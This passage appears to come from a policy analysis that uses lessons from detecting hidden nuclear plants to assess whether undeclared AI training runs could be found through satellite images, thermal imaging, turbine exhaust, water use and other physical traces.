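Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent uranium fuel. When workers chop the fuel and dissolve it in acid, they release krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not hold it and rain does not wash it out of the air. According to data Schoeppner takes from the 1999 study, all of the krypton-85 escapes during routine operation, compared with 8% of the iodine-129 and less than a ten-millionth of the plutonium.

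An operator could try to trap the krypton by cooling the exhaust until the gas separates out. This can capture 99% or more of the krypton, but no plant is known to do it routinely. The equipment is expensive, ozone can build up in it and explode, and an accident could release all the stored krypton at once.

Krypton-85 was first used to estimate total plutonium production. British and American aircraft sampled the air over the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s independent scientists estimated Soviet production from the average krypton-85 concentration in the Northern Hemisphere. They subtracted the contribution from known American production and corrected for radioactive decay. The estimate was rough and did not show where any particular plant was.

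Locating a small plant is harder, because decades of reprocessing have left krypton-85 everywhere. In 2010 the background in the Northern Hemisphere was 1.36 becquerels, or radioactive decays per second, in each cubic metre of air. With a measurement error of 3%, a sample has to exceed that by about 0.08 becquerels to stand two standard deviations clear. Separating 8 kg of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb, releases at least 128 trillion becquerels. A plant that spreads this evenly over a year emits 0.35 trillion a day:

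0.35×10^12 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 4.4×10^12 cubic metres

If that air formed an even layer 1 km deep, it would cover about 4,400 square kilometres. But real plumes mix unevenly, and emissions from other plants make the background fluctuate. In Schoeppner's simulations, the average detectable area was only 850 square kilometres, less than 0.01% of a region the size of China.

A fixed network for detecting krypton would need stations close together. The nuclear test-ban treaty relies on 40 stations for radioactive xenon, which can be 1,000 to 2,000 km apart because xenon decays within days, so little accumulates. A hypothetical krypton network for Europe has a station every 300 km. At the test-ban network's prices, every hundred stations would cost $100 million to $200 million to build and $10 million to $20 million a year to run.

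Schoeppner therefore proposes taking air samples at random places, which also prevents an operator from waiting until the wind blows away from a known station. If a plume covers an area a within a region A, the number of samples needed each day for a probability P of at least one detection within d days is:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ (d × ln(1 − a/A))

A plant that separates 8 kg in a month has an average detectable area of 23,000 square kilometres. The formula gives about 33 samples a day for a 90% chance of detecting it within 30 days in a region of 10 million square kilometres. Schoeppner puts the figure at about 50 for a region with moderate background fluctuations. Detecting a plant that takes a year to separate the same amount would require about 150 samples a day, or nearly 55,000 over the year. The IAEA's own laboratory for environmental samples analyses 400 a year.

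Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* gives similar numbers, based on simulated plumes from 16 hypothetical plants. Monitoring for medium-sized plants would take about 50 samples a day in the ten countries with past, present or planned nuclear programmes, and about 100 across the whole region. Small aircraft or drones could collect the samples.

These estimates of the chance of catching a plume don't account for false alarms. If measurement errors are normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean samples will exceed a threshold of two standard deviations. At 50 samples a day, that is roughly 34 false alarms a month, alongside two or three genuine detections if there is a plant to find. Schoeppner suggests returning to a suspicious spot the next day. This would remove many measurement errors, but by then the wind may have moved a real plume.

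Reducing the background from lawful plants would help more. If all declared reprocessing stopped, the number of samples needed would fall by about 60% after ten years and 90% after thirty. Schoeppner judged it virtually impossible to find a hidden plant in Europe, where large French and British plants were operating in 2018.

Enrichment plants are even harder to detect from afar because they release no equivalent of krypton-85. Any uranium gas that leaks reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles, which settle or catch in filters. The Office of Technology Assessment considers that a small, carefully built plant with good filters, making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, could be quite difficult to detect. Older enrichment methods waste so much energy that their heat might reveal the plant, but centrifuges are far more efficient.

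Among nuclear facilities, reactors most resemble data centres in the heat they give off. A reactor that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year emits about 30 MW of heat, somewhat less than the example training run of 10^26 FLOP. Infrared sensors on aircraft or satellites can detect that much heat, but the operator can make it less conspicuous by building the reactor in an industrial area or beside a power station.

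### What distance costs

Measurements near working reprocessing plants show how quickly krypton-85 becomes harder to detect. Schoeppner gives the smallest rate of plutonium separation that a detector could reliably register at several distances:

| Distance from plant | Smallest detectable rate | Plant that supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 g a week | Karlsruhe, Germany |
| 5 km | 40 g a week | Karlsruhe |
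| 40 km | 200 g a week | Karlsruhe |
| 60 km | 6,300 g a week | Tokai, Japan |
| 130 km | 1,000 g a week | Karlsruhe |

At Karlsruhe, a detector 0.7 km away can detect a plant 500 times smaller than a detector 130 km away can. The Tokai figure is worse than the 130 km figure for Karlsruhe, even though the distance at Tokai was less than half as great. *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (Kemp and Schlosser, 2008) found that the detection rate at Tokai depended mainly on the weather, which fits this result.

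For a known plant, two or three downwind stations are enough to check that it has stopped working, but their location matters. A detector in south-western Jordan would register reprocessing at Israel's Dimona site on only about 10% of days. In the 1990s Russian intelligence placed American detection equipment in its embassy in Pyongyang, about 100 km from North Korea's reprocessing plant. Schoeppner estimates that a detector there would pick up emissions on about 15% of the days they occurred if the plant separated 8 kg of plutonium every two months.

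The nuclear evidence suggests using other information to choose a site, then physical sampling to test what is happening there. Searching a whole region has worked much less well, even for krypton-85, which operators can hardly contain and few other activities release. A tip that lets inspectors move a detector from the next province to the perimeter fence can help more than a large improvement in the detector itself. For an AI training run, that tip might come from customs records or an informant.

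### The soil sample from Khartoum

Sampling close to a suspected site can still mislead. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. It justified the attack by saying that a soil sample from near the factory contained EMPTA, a precursor of the nerve agent VX. According to Rouhi's *Analytical credibility* (1999), the United States had supposedly obtained the sample two months before the strike, and a laboratory had analysed it a month after it was collected. US officials released almost no other information about the sample.

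Even if the laboratory identified EMPTA correctly, finding it in the soil would not prove that the site was a weapons plant. Someone could have made the chemical elsewhere and stored it there or spilled it in transit. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that the sample showed only that the chemical had been present months before the attack, whereas a lawful target had to be serving a military purpose when it was attacked.

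US officials' claim that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use was also disputed. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet, cites a front-page New York Times article in which the international agency overseeing the chemical weapons treaty contradicted them. A lawful use would not by itself explain why EMPTA was in Khartoum, but it would mean that a weapons programme was not the only possible source.

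The factory's owner then hired Thomas Tullius, who chaired the chemistry department at Boston University, to oversee a second study. Investigators took samples from 13 locations, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory (World Socialist Web Site, 1999). Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product. Because the samples included the septic tank, these results are fairly strong evidence against regular production. They are weaker evidence about the original sample, which came from a different spot at an earlier date. The owner also had an obvious interest in the result.

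According to Human Rights Watch, the American government refused to let an independent laboratory analyse its soil sample and rejected Sudan's call for a United Nations investigation. The IAEA, by contrast, removes the country and place from the label of each swipe sample, uses laboratories in several countries, and includes control samples whose contents it already knows. An outside laboratory working under such rules could have checked whether the soil sample contained EMPTA, but could not have determined who put it there.

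## Can cooling equipment and heat be recognised from above?

Nuclear inspectors usually found hidden work only after other information had led them to the right building. Satellite images might supply that first lead for AI training runs, because most large AI data centres keep cooling equipment outdoors. An analyst who recognises the equipment can estimate how much heat it can remove, and from that how many chips the building could hold.

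A chip turns almost all of its electricity into heat. It moves electric charge back and forth through billions of tiny switches, and their resistance converts the energy to heat. The finished model stores practically none of the energy, and the signals leaving the building by optical fibre carry away very little. A site that draws 40 MW must therefore shed about 40 MW of heat throughout the run.

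### Cooling equipment from 0.1 to 100 MW

Cooling equipment becomes easier to recognise as the heat load grows. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes and use a 2018 US government survey of commercial buildings to show how common each type of equipment is. A 0.1 MW site, or about 100 H100s, fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor condensers look like those of an ordinary air conditioner. At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or concrete pad that are also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

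| Heat to remove | Typical outdoor equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | Condensers like those of packaged air conditioners | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of all kinds: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 10 MW | Groups of tall cooling towers on the ground | Cooling towers of all sizes: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square metres, 43% of larger ones |
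| 100 MW | Several very large cooling towers, or long rows of chillers | No separate figure |

A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a group of cooling towers beside one that small would be unusual. Even so, if 3% of a country's one million small commercial buildings had a cooling tower, there would be 30,000 such buildings, although many of the towers would be modest rooftop units.

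An operator can also choose a type of cooling that doesn't need towers. The OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers even though each building needs about 147 MW, according to Epoch AI. A 10 MW site could do the same. But a chiller rated at 300 tons (the industry's unit of cooling capacity) removes only about 1 MW of heat, so the operator would need at least ten, which would also look odd around a 2,000-square-metre building.

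### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has published a detailed method for estimating computing capacity from images of cooling equipment. Its analysts find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and rarely begin with a satellite image. They sometimes come across one site while studying another. For example, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

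If a source names only a city or county, the analysts search images of the area by eye. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. When images are not enough, a building permit often gives a more precise address.

To tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory, the analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, all close to the same large building. The combination is much more informative than any one feature. Of the three, substations vary the most in how they look from above, because in China a rectangular building often covers them.

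Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, small enough to show cleared land and new buildings. To count fans, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A fan 5.5 metres across would be about 18 pixels wide in a 30-centimetre image but would not fill one Sentinel-2 pixel.

Epoch AI then estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas convert cooling into power:

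power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = power for computing × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies as well as from the computers. The peak overhead is the site's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies unless it has better evidence.

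One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW under a standard industry conversion. Cooling capacity lies between the power used for computing and the total site power. If total power at peak is 1.2 times computing power, the building's computing equipment could draw between about 175 and 210 MW.

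The match in Omaha is unusually close. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy on a new site, because the analysts adjusted the model using the same reference data.

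Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

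The last step is to divide the power for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For an H100, this total is about 1.45 kW, so 100 MW would supply roughly 69,000. When the analysts don't know which chips a building contains, they infer this from the owner's known purchases, allowing three months between sale and installation.

This inference is much weaker for an undeclared site, whose owner may be unknown. Even if analysts measured the cooling perfectly, 100 MW of computing power would mean about 118,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2 but only 48,000 at that of Huawei's Horinger site.

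Operators can also replace chips without changing the building much. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site had 237 MW for computing and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds, while computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold. An observer who relied on cooling equipment alone would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

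Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by early December it covered 46%. These figures don't measure the share of hidden sites that the method would find, because the analysts began with public information about most of the sites, and the owners had little reason to disguise them.

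### Can software recognise a data centre?

Searching a whole country would require software to pick out candidates from images. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier for this, which sorts pictures by whether they contain a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They do not give the total number of sites in the test or the false-alarm rate.

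It is hard to tell how reliable the perfect score is without knowing how many larger sites were tested. If there were ten, a program that normally detects 74% of such sites would find all ten about one time in 20. If there were 100, a program would have to normally detect about 97% of such sites to have the same chance of a perfect score.

The result for small sites is uncertain as well, because a program that normally found 30% of them would miss four in a row about a quarter of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which the program begins to fail could be anywhere in that range.

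Koopmanschap and Barten use these results to support their estimate that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. They warn that the figure is based on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the minimum detectable size. More effort or the resources of an intelligence agency might make smaller sites detectable.

Under the assumptions of the earlier sizing example, a 10 MW site could perform 2.5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A satellite search that found every site above 10 MW would therefore cover runs at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, unless the developer spread the run over more than a year or used more efficient chips. The search could miss runs at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which need only about 4 MW for 100 days.

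In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better documented test, though of a different task. They collected 18,756 square image tiles from around the world, each 600 metres wide and centred on a facility that volunteers had labelled on the online map OpenStreetMap. They tested seven image-recognition models on 13 types of facility, using free images with 10-metre pixels, and reported scores for ten of the types. To keep the models from benefiting from familiar surroundings, they divided the world into blocks 200 km wide and used separate blocks for training and testing.

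The best model's F1 score on data centres was 77.6%, which is strong for images too coarse to show an individual fan. It scored 85.3% on airports and 82.1% on train stations. F1 combines the share of real data centres that the model found with the share of its data-centre labels that were correct. If those two shares were equal, the model missed about 22% of the data centres, and about 22% of its data-centre labels were wrong.

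However, the task was easier than a real search. Every test image had one of the 13 types of facility at its centre. Besides data centres, these included solar farms, sewage works and storage tanks, but not warehouses or factories, which look much more like data centres. The labels also did not distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones.

### Ajman and Memphis

Human analysts can learn more from images once they know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy research organisation, published two case studies by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's map. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements about a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of its construction, then identifies the equipment at Colossus, xAI's completed data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

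The developer Khazna planned a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls in Ajman. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards there, five months before the company announced the project. Khazna said in its October announcement that work had begun, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supports this.

Later claims were less accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have neared completion only around August. FAS acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". The opening date also slipped. Khazna first promised the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for completing the initial phase.

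In Memphis, the analyst identified cooling towers, air-cooled chillers and three substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two of the substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the analyst estimated another 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

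The Memphis images also showed a breach of a local rule. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the site by April 2025, although permits had been offered for only 15. xAI began removing some of them after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Counting turbines can be enough to show a breach because they stand outdoors and a permit limits their number. This method doesn't work for a limit on training compute, which doesn't restrict the number of any object that stands outdoors.

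Both case studies began with a known address. FAS considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones may look like generic industrial buildings. It also describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. Clymer's results suggest that FAS may be too pessimistic about large sites, but they do not refute its view, because nobody has published a false-alarm rate that would show how the program performs across a whole country.

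Cost is another obstacle to a wide search. FAS lists commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, photographing a region of 10 million square kilometres once would cost $150 million. Searchers could save most of that by using free images to find new construction and buying commercial images of only those areas. Clouds can block the view in both free and commercial images.

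Construction gives observers a long time to notice a purpose-built site. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was operating by June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Observers therefore had about 20 months to spot the site before a training run could begin. FAS suggests using images from the construction period to estimate the number of rows of computer cabinets from the exposed foundations. Once the building is finished, the roof hides the chips. A developer who moves into an existing warehouse avoids most of this exposure and only has to add power and cooling equipment.

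### Is the site running?

Cooling equipment indicates how much computing a building could support, but not whether the equipment is running. Ordinary satellite images sometimes show signs that it is. Epoch AI judged that Huawei's first building was operating, partly because there were coloured smears on its cooling-tower fans. These smears appear when a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the fan blades move in between. In March 2026 the analysts saw condensed water vapour above some of that building's towers. A neighbouring building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity.

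Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so they can work at night and do not depend on visible vapour or moving fans. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes using thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels to tell when a finished data centre starts operating. The images are meant to show which chillers and substations are warm, and so whether all or only part of the site is running. FAS recommends thermal imaging for future research on data centres, and notes that SatVu launched a second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026.

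SatVu sells these images and gives no error rate for its judgements. Its example site, in Rockdale, Texas, is a bitcoin mine, whose equipment turns electricity into heat just as AI chips do. A thermal image could therefore show that a suspected site is operating, but not what it is computing.

Free thermal images are much coarser. The US satellite Landsat records surface temperature in pixels 100 metres wide and passes every 16 days (*HeatMat*, 2026). A 2,000-square-metre building would fill only a fifth of one pixel, so its heat would blend with that of the surrounding ground. In a 3.5-metre image, the same building would cover about 160 pixels. Landsat would also pass only six or seven times during a 100-day run.

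Clouds further reduce the number of useful images, although SatVu advertises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather". Clouds absorb thermal radiation from the ground and emit their own. Alfouly (2026) explains in *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* that the satellite then measures the temperature of the cloud top, so the reading is useless for the surface below. Thin clouds can make a surface appear cooler than it is. More frequent passes would help, and DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu hopes to offer up to 20 a day with a future group of satellites.

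Thermal images are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering 10 million square kilometres once would take 625,000 images. For a known building, a few images from before and after the suspected start date might be enough to show that it had begun operating, but they would not show how much computing it did. Epoch AI's overview of data centres puts average power use at 60% to 80% of capacity, so a site that is clearly running may be using much less power than its cooling can support.

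### One hidden site among 100,000 buildings

False alarms become a much bigger problem when a search moves from known data centres to buildings in general. Consider a hypothetical region with 100,000 large buildings, one of which conceals an undeclared AI data centre. A classifier detects such a site 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. These are generous figures, since no published test has shown that a classifier can reach them in a real search. The expected number of false alarms is:

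99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The chance that any particular flagged building is the hidden site is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

The search is still useful because it cuts 100,000 candidates to about 1,000 and probably keeps the right one. But each remaining building has only about a 0.1% chance of being the right one, which is too low to justify an inspection. For a flag to be correct about half the time, the classifier's false alarm rate would have to fall from one building in 100 to about one in 100,000.

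Analysts could instead examine all 1,000 flagged buildings in sharper images. FAS puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $500 each, the images would cost $500,000. If the analysts kept the hidden site 95% of the time and wrongly kept 1% of the other buildings, about ten false alarms would remain, and the chance that a remaining building is the hidden site would rise to about 8%.

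That calculation assumes that the software and the analysts make unrelated mistakes, but a factory with large chillers and backup generators could fool both, because both use that equipment as evidence. Evidence from a different source, such as electricity records, would be more useful at this stage than examining the roof again.

Some alarms will also come from lawful data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. Even a classifier that never mistook another building for a data centre would flag all of these if it could detect sites that small. Investigators would need a reliable register of declared sites to exclude the lawful ones.

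Searching only new buildings would reduce the false alarms before anyone bought sharper images. If 2,000 of the 100,000 buildings were new and the hidden site was among them, the same classifier would produce about 20 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 22 would be correct. A developer could avoid this filter by putting the chips in an old factory.

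## Do exhaust, water and noise give a site away?

At an AI site, gas turbines and diesel generators release exhaust, cooling towers lose water, chillers can leak refrigerant, and fans and transformers make noise. The chips themselves burn no fuel and use up no chemicals, so they give off nothing like the vapour from an explosives workshop. The evidence is strongest for turbine exhaust, because two research groups have measured it by satellite at one of the world's largest AI sites.

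### Measuring a plume from orbit

Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 km from the data centre and across the state line from Memphis. The heat in a turbine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, so a satellite can measure how much of it lies above a patch of ground. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour of daylight, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km.

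A single image may be too noisy to show a plume. Gauld and colleagues therefore took all the cloud-free images from each two-week period and discarded those with winds below 3 metres per second. They rotated the rest so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them. The exhaust falls along the same line in every rotated image, so it remains in the average, while random errors tend to cancel.

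The city of Memphis produces nitrogen dioxide too. To remove it, they subtracted an average image of the same place from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived. They then converted the remaining plume into an emission rate:

emission rate = nitrogen dioxide per metre of plume × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for the nitrogen oxides that are not nitrogen dioxide. As a check, the researchers applied the method to seven US power plants that continuously monitor their own emissions. The satellite readings were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so the researchers multiplied the Southaven results by 1.78.

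A plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Emissions averaged 870 kg an hour after February 2026 and peaked at about 1,250 kg an hour in August. A gas power station 1.5 km from the turbines averaged only 21 kg an hour, far too little to explain the plume.

In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with catalysts that remove most of the nitrogen oxides. Together these turbines would emit about 47 kg of the gases an hour, too little for the satellite method to detect. The measured average was about 19 times higher, but this does not prove a breach of the permit, because the turbines actually running were temporary ones. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state had exempted these from the usual permits. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had catalysts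 in late July.

The first turbines arrived in August 2025, about four months before the first detection. A 100-day training run could have finished in that time.

### Searching without an address

Gauld and colleagues already knew where the turbines were. State regulators had written to xAI about them before any arrived, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports on thermal drone footage of them. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that thermal images had also shown heat from 33 of the 35 turbines at the older Colossus 1 site. The satellite study also relied on earlier images of Southaven to separate the new plume from the city's pollution. It shows that satellites can measure the plume from uncontrolled turbines at a known location, but it doesn't show that they can find an unknown one. The plume also isn't evidence of computing,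 since the same turbines could have powered a steelworks.

Qiang and colleagues searched the contiguous United States without preset locations. They compared TEMPO images from 2026 with images from the same dates and hours in the two previous years, looking for places where nitrogen dioxide had risen relative to the surrounding area. For August and September, Southaven ranked first among 227,072 grid cells. For April to July, they repeated the search with 52 usable combinations of settings. Southaven ranked first in 22 and second in the other 30, each time behind a wildfire in Colorado.

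So exhaust could plausibly provide the first lead to a very large site. But the search worked because the turbines were new. When Qiang and colleagues ranked places by the level of nitrogen dioxide instead of the increase, Southaven fell to ninth, behind long-standing industrial centres. Southaven was also an exceptionally large source, with about 1.7 GW of turbines installed by late summer. To find smaller sources, investigators would have to follow up many lower-ranked peaks, including those caused by fires and ordinary factories.

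Placing turbines beside an existing power station makes their plume harder to attribute. Colossus 1 is about 1.7 km from one, and Qiang and colleagues decided not to attribute the change in nitrogen dioxide there to the data centre. An analysis commissioned by TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide in the area rose by only 3% after June 2024, while peak levels immediately around the site rose by 79%. Whether the site stands out therefore depends largely on whether analysts use averages or peaks.

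Ground stations would have missed the Southaven plume. The increase fell by half within about 4 km of the turbines, but the nearest recently active official monitor was 25 km away. Satellite readings above that monitor showed no detectable rise.

### Cleaner power leaves no visible plume

Qiang and colleagues estimate that four months of observations at Southaven could reveal emissions of about 100 kg an hour. For an 80% chance of detection, the rate would have to be about 150. Their emission figures for turbines with and without catalysts show how much power an operator could generate before reaching the lower threshold:

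| Power source | Nitrogen oxides per MWh | Emissions at 40 MW | Output that reaches 100 kg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines without catalysts | 0.46 kg | 18 kg an hour | 220 MW |
| Gas turbines with catalysts | 0.04 kg | 1.6 kg an hour | 2,500 MW |
| Public grid | None at the site | None | Never |

The 10^26 FLOP run at 40 MW in the earlier example would go unnoticed even if its turbines had no emission controls. On the same assumptions, 220 MW for 100 days would support a run of about 5×10^26 FLOP, and 2,500 MW would support one of about 6×10^27.

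A permit application for the Abilene site in Texas lists ten gas turbines, all with catalysts. Qiang and colleagues found no significant increase in nitrogen dioxide there between April and July 2026, compared with the same months of 2024. They also found none at a large data centre under construction in Louisiana, so building work did not produce a visible plume either.

A developer hiding a training run could easily afford catalysts. Qiang and colleagues put the initial cost of fitting them to 29 new turbines, with a combined capacity of 891 MW, at $96.7 million in 2019 dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the capital cost of that data centre at $35.8 billion, so the catalysts would add about 0.3%. Nuclear operators, by contrast, can hardly contain krypton-85. Taking power from the grid would remove the plume altogether, but the site's consumption would then appear in grid records.

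Even a visible plume is a poor guide to how much power a site uses. Qiang and colleagues estimated emissions of 216 kg an hour from April to July, about a quarter of the average in the satellite study. They used turbine specifications and operating hours that a consultant had submitted for the operator. A separate calculation from scheduled gas deliveries gave 181 to 309 kg an hour for mid-July to September. This supports the lower estimate, but it also assumes standard emission rates, which badly performing turbines could exceed. A lawsuit alleges more than 5,000 tons a year (about 520 kg an hour, if those are US tons), according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

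An analyst who divided 870 kg an hour by the 0.46 kg per MWh in the table would get about 1,890 MW, more than the 1,771 MW capacity of all the turbines installed by August. By Qiang and colleagues' figures, the turbines generated an average of only about 590 MW from April to July. This error would carry directly into any estimate of the number of chips.

### Water lost and water drained

Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so a site that shed all of its 40 MW by evaporation in cooling towers would lose:

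40,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 16.7 kg a second, or about 1,440 cubic metres a day

Evaporation leaves dissolved salts behind, and operators must drain some of the water before the salts damage the equipment. The amount a site takes in therefore depends on how concentrated they let the salts become:

water taken in = water evaporated × C ÷ (C − 1)

Here C is the salt concentration of the tower's water divided by that of the incoming water. If C is 4, the site takes in about 1,920 cubic metres of water a day and drains 480.

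Google's data centre in Douglas County, Georgia, withdrew 422 million gallons of water in 2021, or nearly 4,400 cubic metres a day, according to Trellis' *Sip or guzzle*. If all of it went through cooling towers, the average heat load would have been about 61 MW with C at 2, or 106 MW with C at 8. Water records alone would therefore leave considerable uncertainty about a site's power use, even if its cooling system were known.

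Only about 3% of the Georgia water, 13.2 million gallons, was drinking water. The site relies on reclaimed wastewater, which Google diverts and treats at a plant about five miles away. Someone searching the drinking-water utility's accounts for unusually large customers would have seen only a small part of the site's demand. Even the full figure would not have identified the site as a data centre, because power stations, refineries, paper mills and breweries also use large amounts of water.

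Company-wide water totals are even less useful. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company's projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, about 78% of its freshwater consumption, which implies that it consumed about 9.9 billion gallons. The 40 MW site in the example would evaporate 38 million gallons over 100 days, or 0.4% of that. Google also publishes annual water use for individual data centre locations, but a developer hiding a site would have no reason to do the same.

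Some data centres avoid most of this water use. Google chooses air cooling or recycled water where local supplies are at high risk, and its new site in Horndal, Sweden, will use air cooling instead of drawing from a nearby lake, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. Air cooling uses more electricity, however. WaterWorld's *Google expands water stewardship efforts as data center growth increases pressure* reports Google's estimate that water cooling can cut a data centre's energy use by roughly 10% in some regions. Without that saving, a 40 MW load would rise to about 44 MW. An operator could therefore remove the water trace with a modest increase in power, though the site would be slightly easier to find through its electricity use and heat.

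The drained water contains concentrated salts and the chemicals that operators add to prevent corrosion, mineral deposits and bacterial growth. In the 40 MW example, the 480 cubic metres drained each day would make up about 0.6% of the flow through a sewage plant the size of Utrecht's. If the drained water contained 10 milligrams of a treatment chemical per litre, it would be diluted to about 56 micrograms per litre at the plant. Laboratories can measure some drugs at concentrations thousands of times lower, so dilution would not necessarily hide the chemical. But hospitals, factories and office blocks use similar chemicals in their own cooling towers, so a match would point to a cooling tower upstream without showing what it cooled.

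No one appears to have published a test of whether water use or cooling chemicals can locate an unknown data centre. The Georgia figures come from a site whose owner discloses its water use, and they don't show how many false alarms a search would produce.

### Refrigerants and diesel tests

Chillers circulate refrigerant in a sealed circuit, so any release comes from leaks or maintenance. Suppose a 40 MW site has 40 chillers, each holding 200 kg of refrigerant, and they lose 2% a year. The site would leak 160 kg a year, or about 18 grams an hour. That is thousands of times less than the nitrogen oxide emissions needed for detection at Southaven, although a sensitive instrument beside the fence might still pick it up. Supermarkets, cold stores and hospitals leak refrigerants too. The figures in this example are assumed, and actual losses at an AI data centre could be higher or lower.

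Backup diesel generators produce far more pollution, but only briefly. If an operator tested 40 MW of generators together for an hour, emitting 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, the test would release 240 kg, or only 0.7 kg an hour averaged over two weeks. TEMPO might capture the hour of the test, but Gauld and colleagues warn that random error can exceed 50% for a single satellite pass. The operator could also test 20 generators one at a time, releasing 12 kg in each test.

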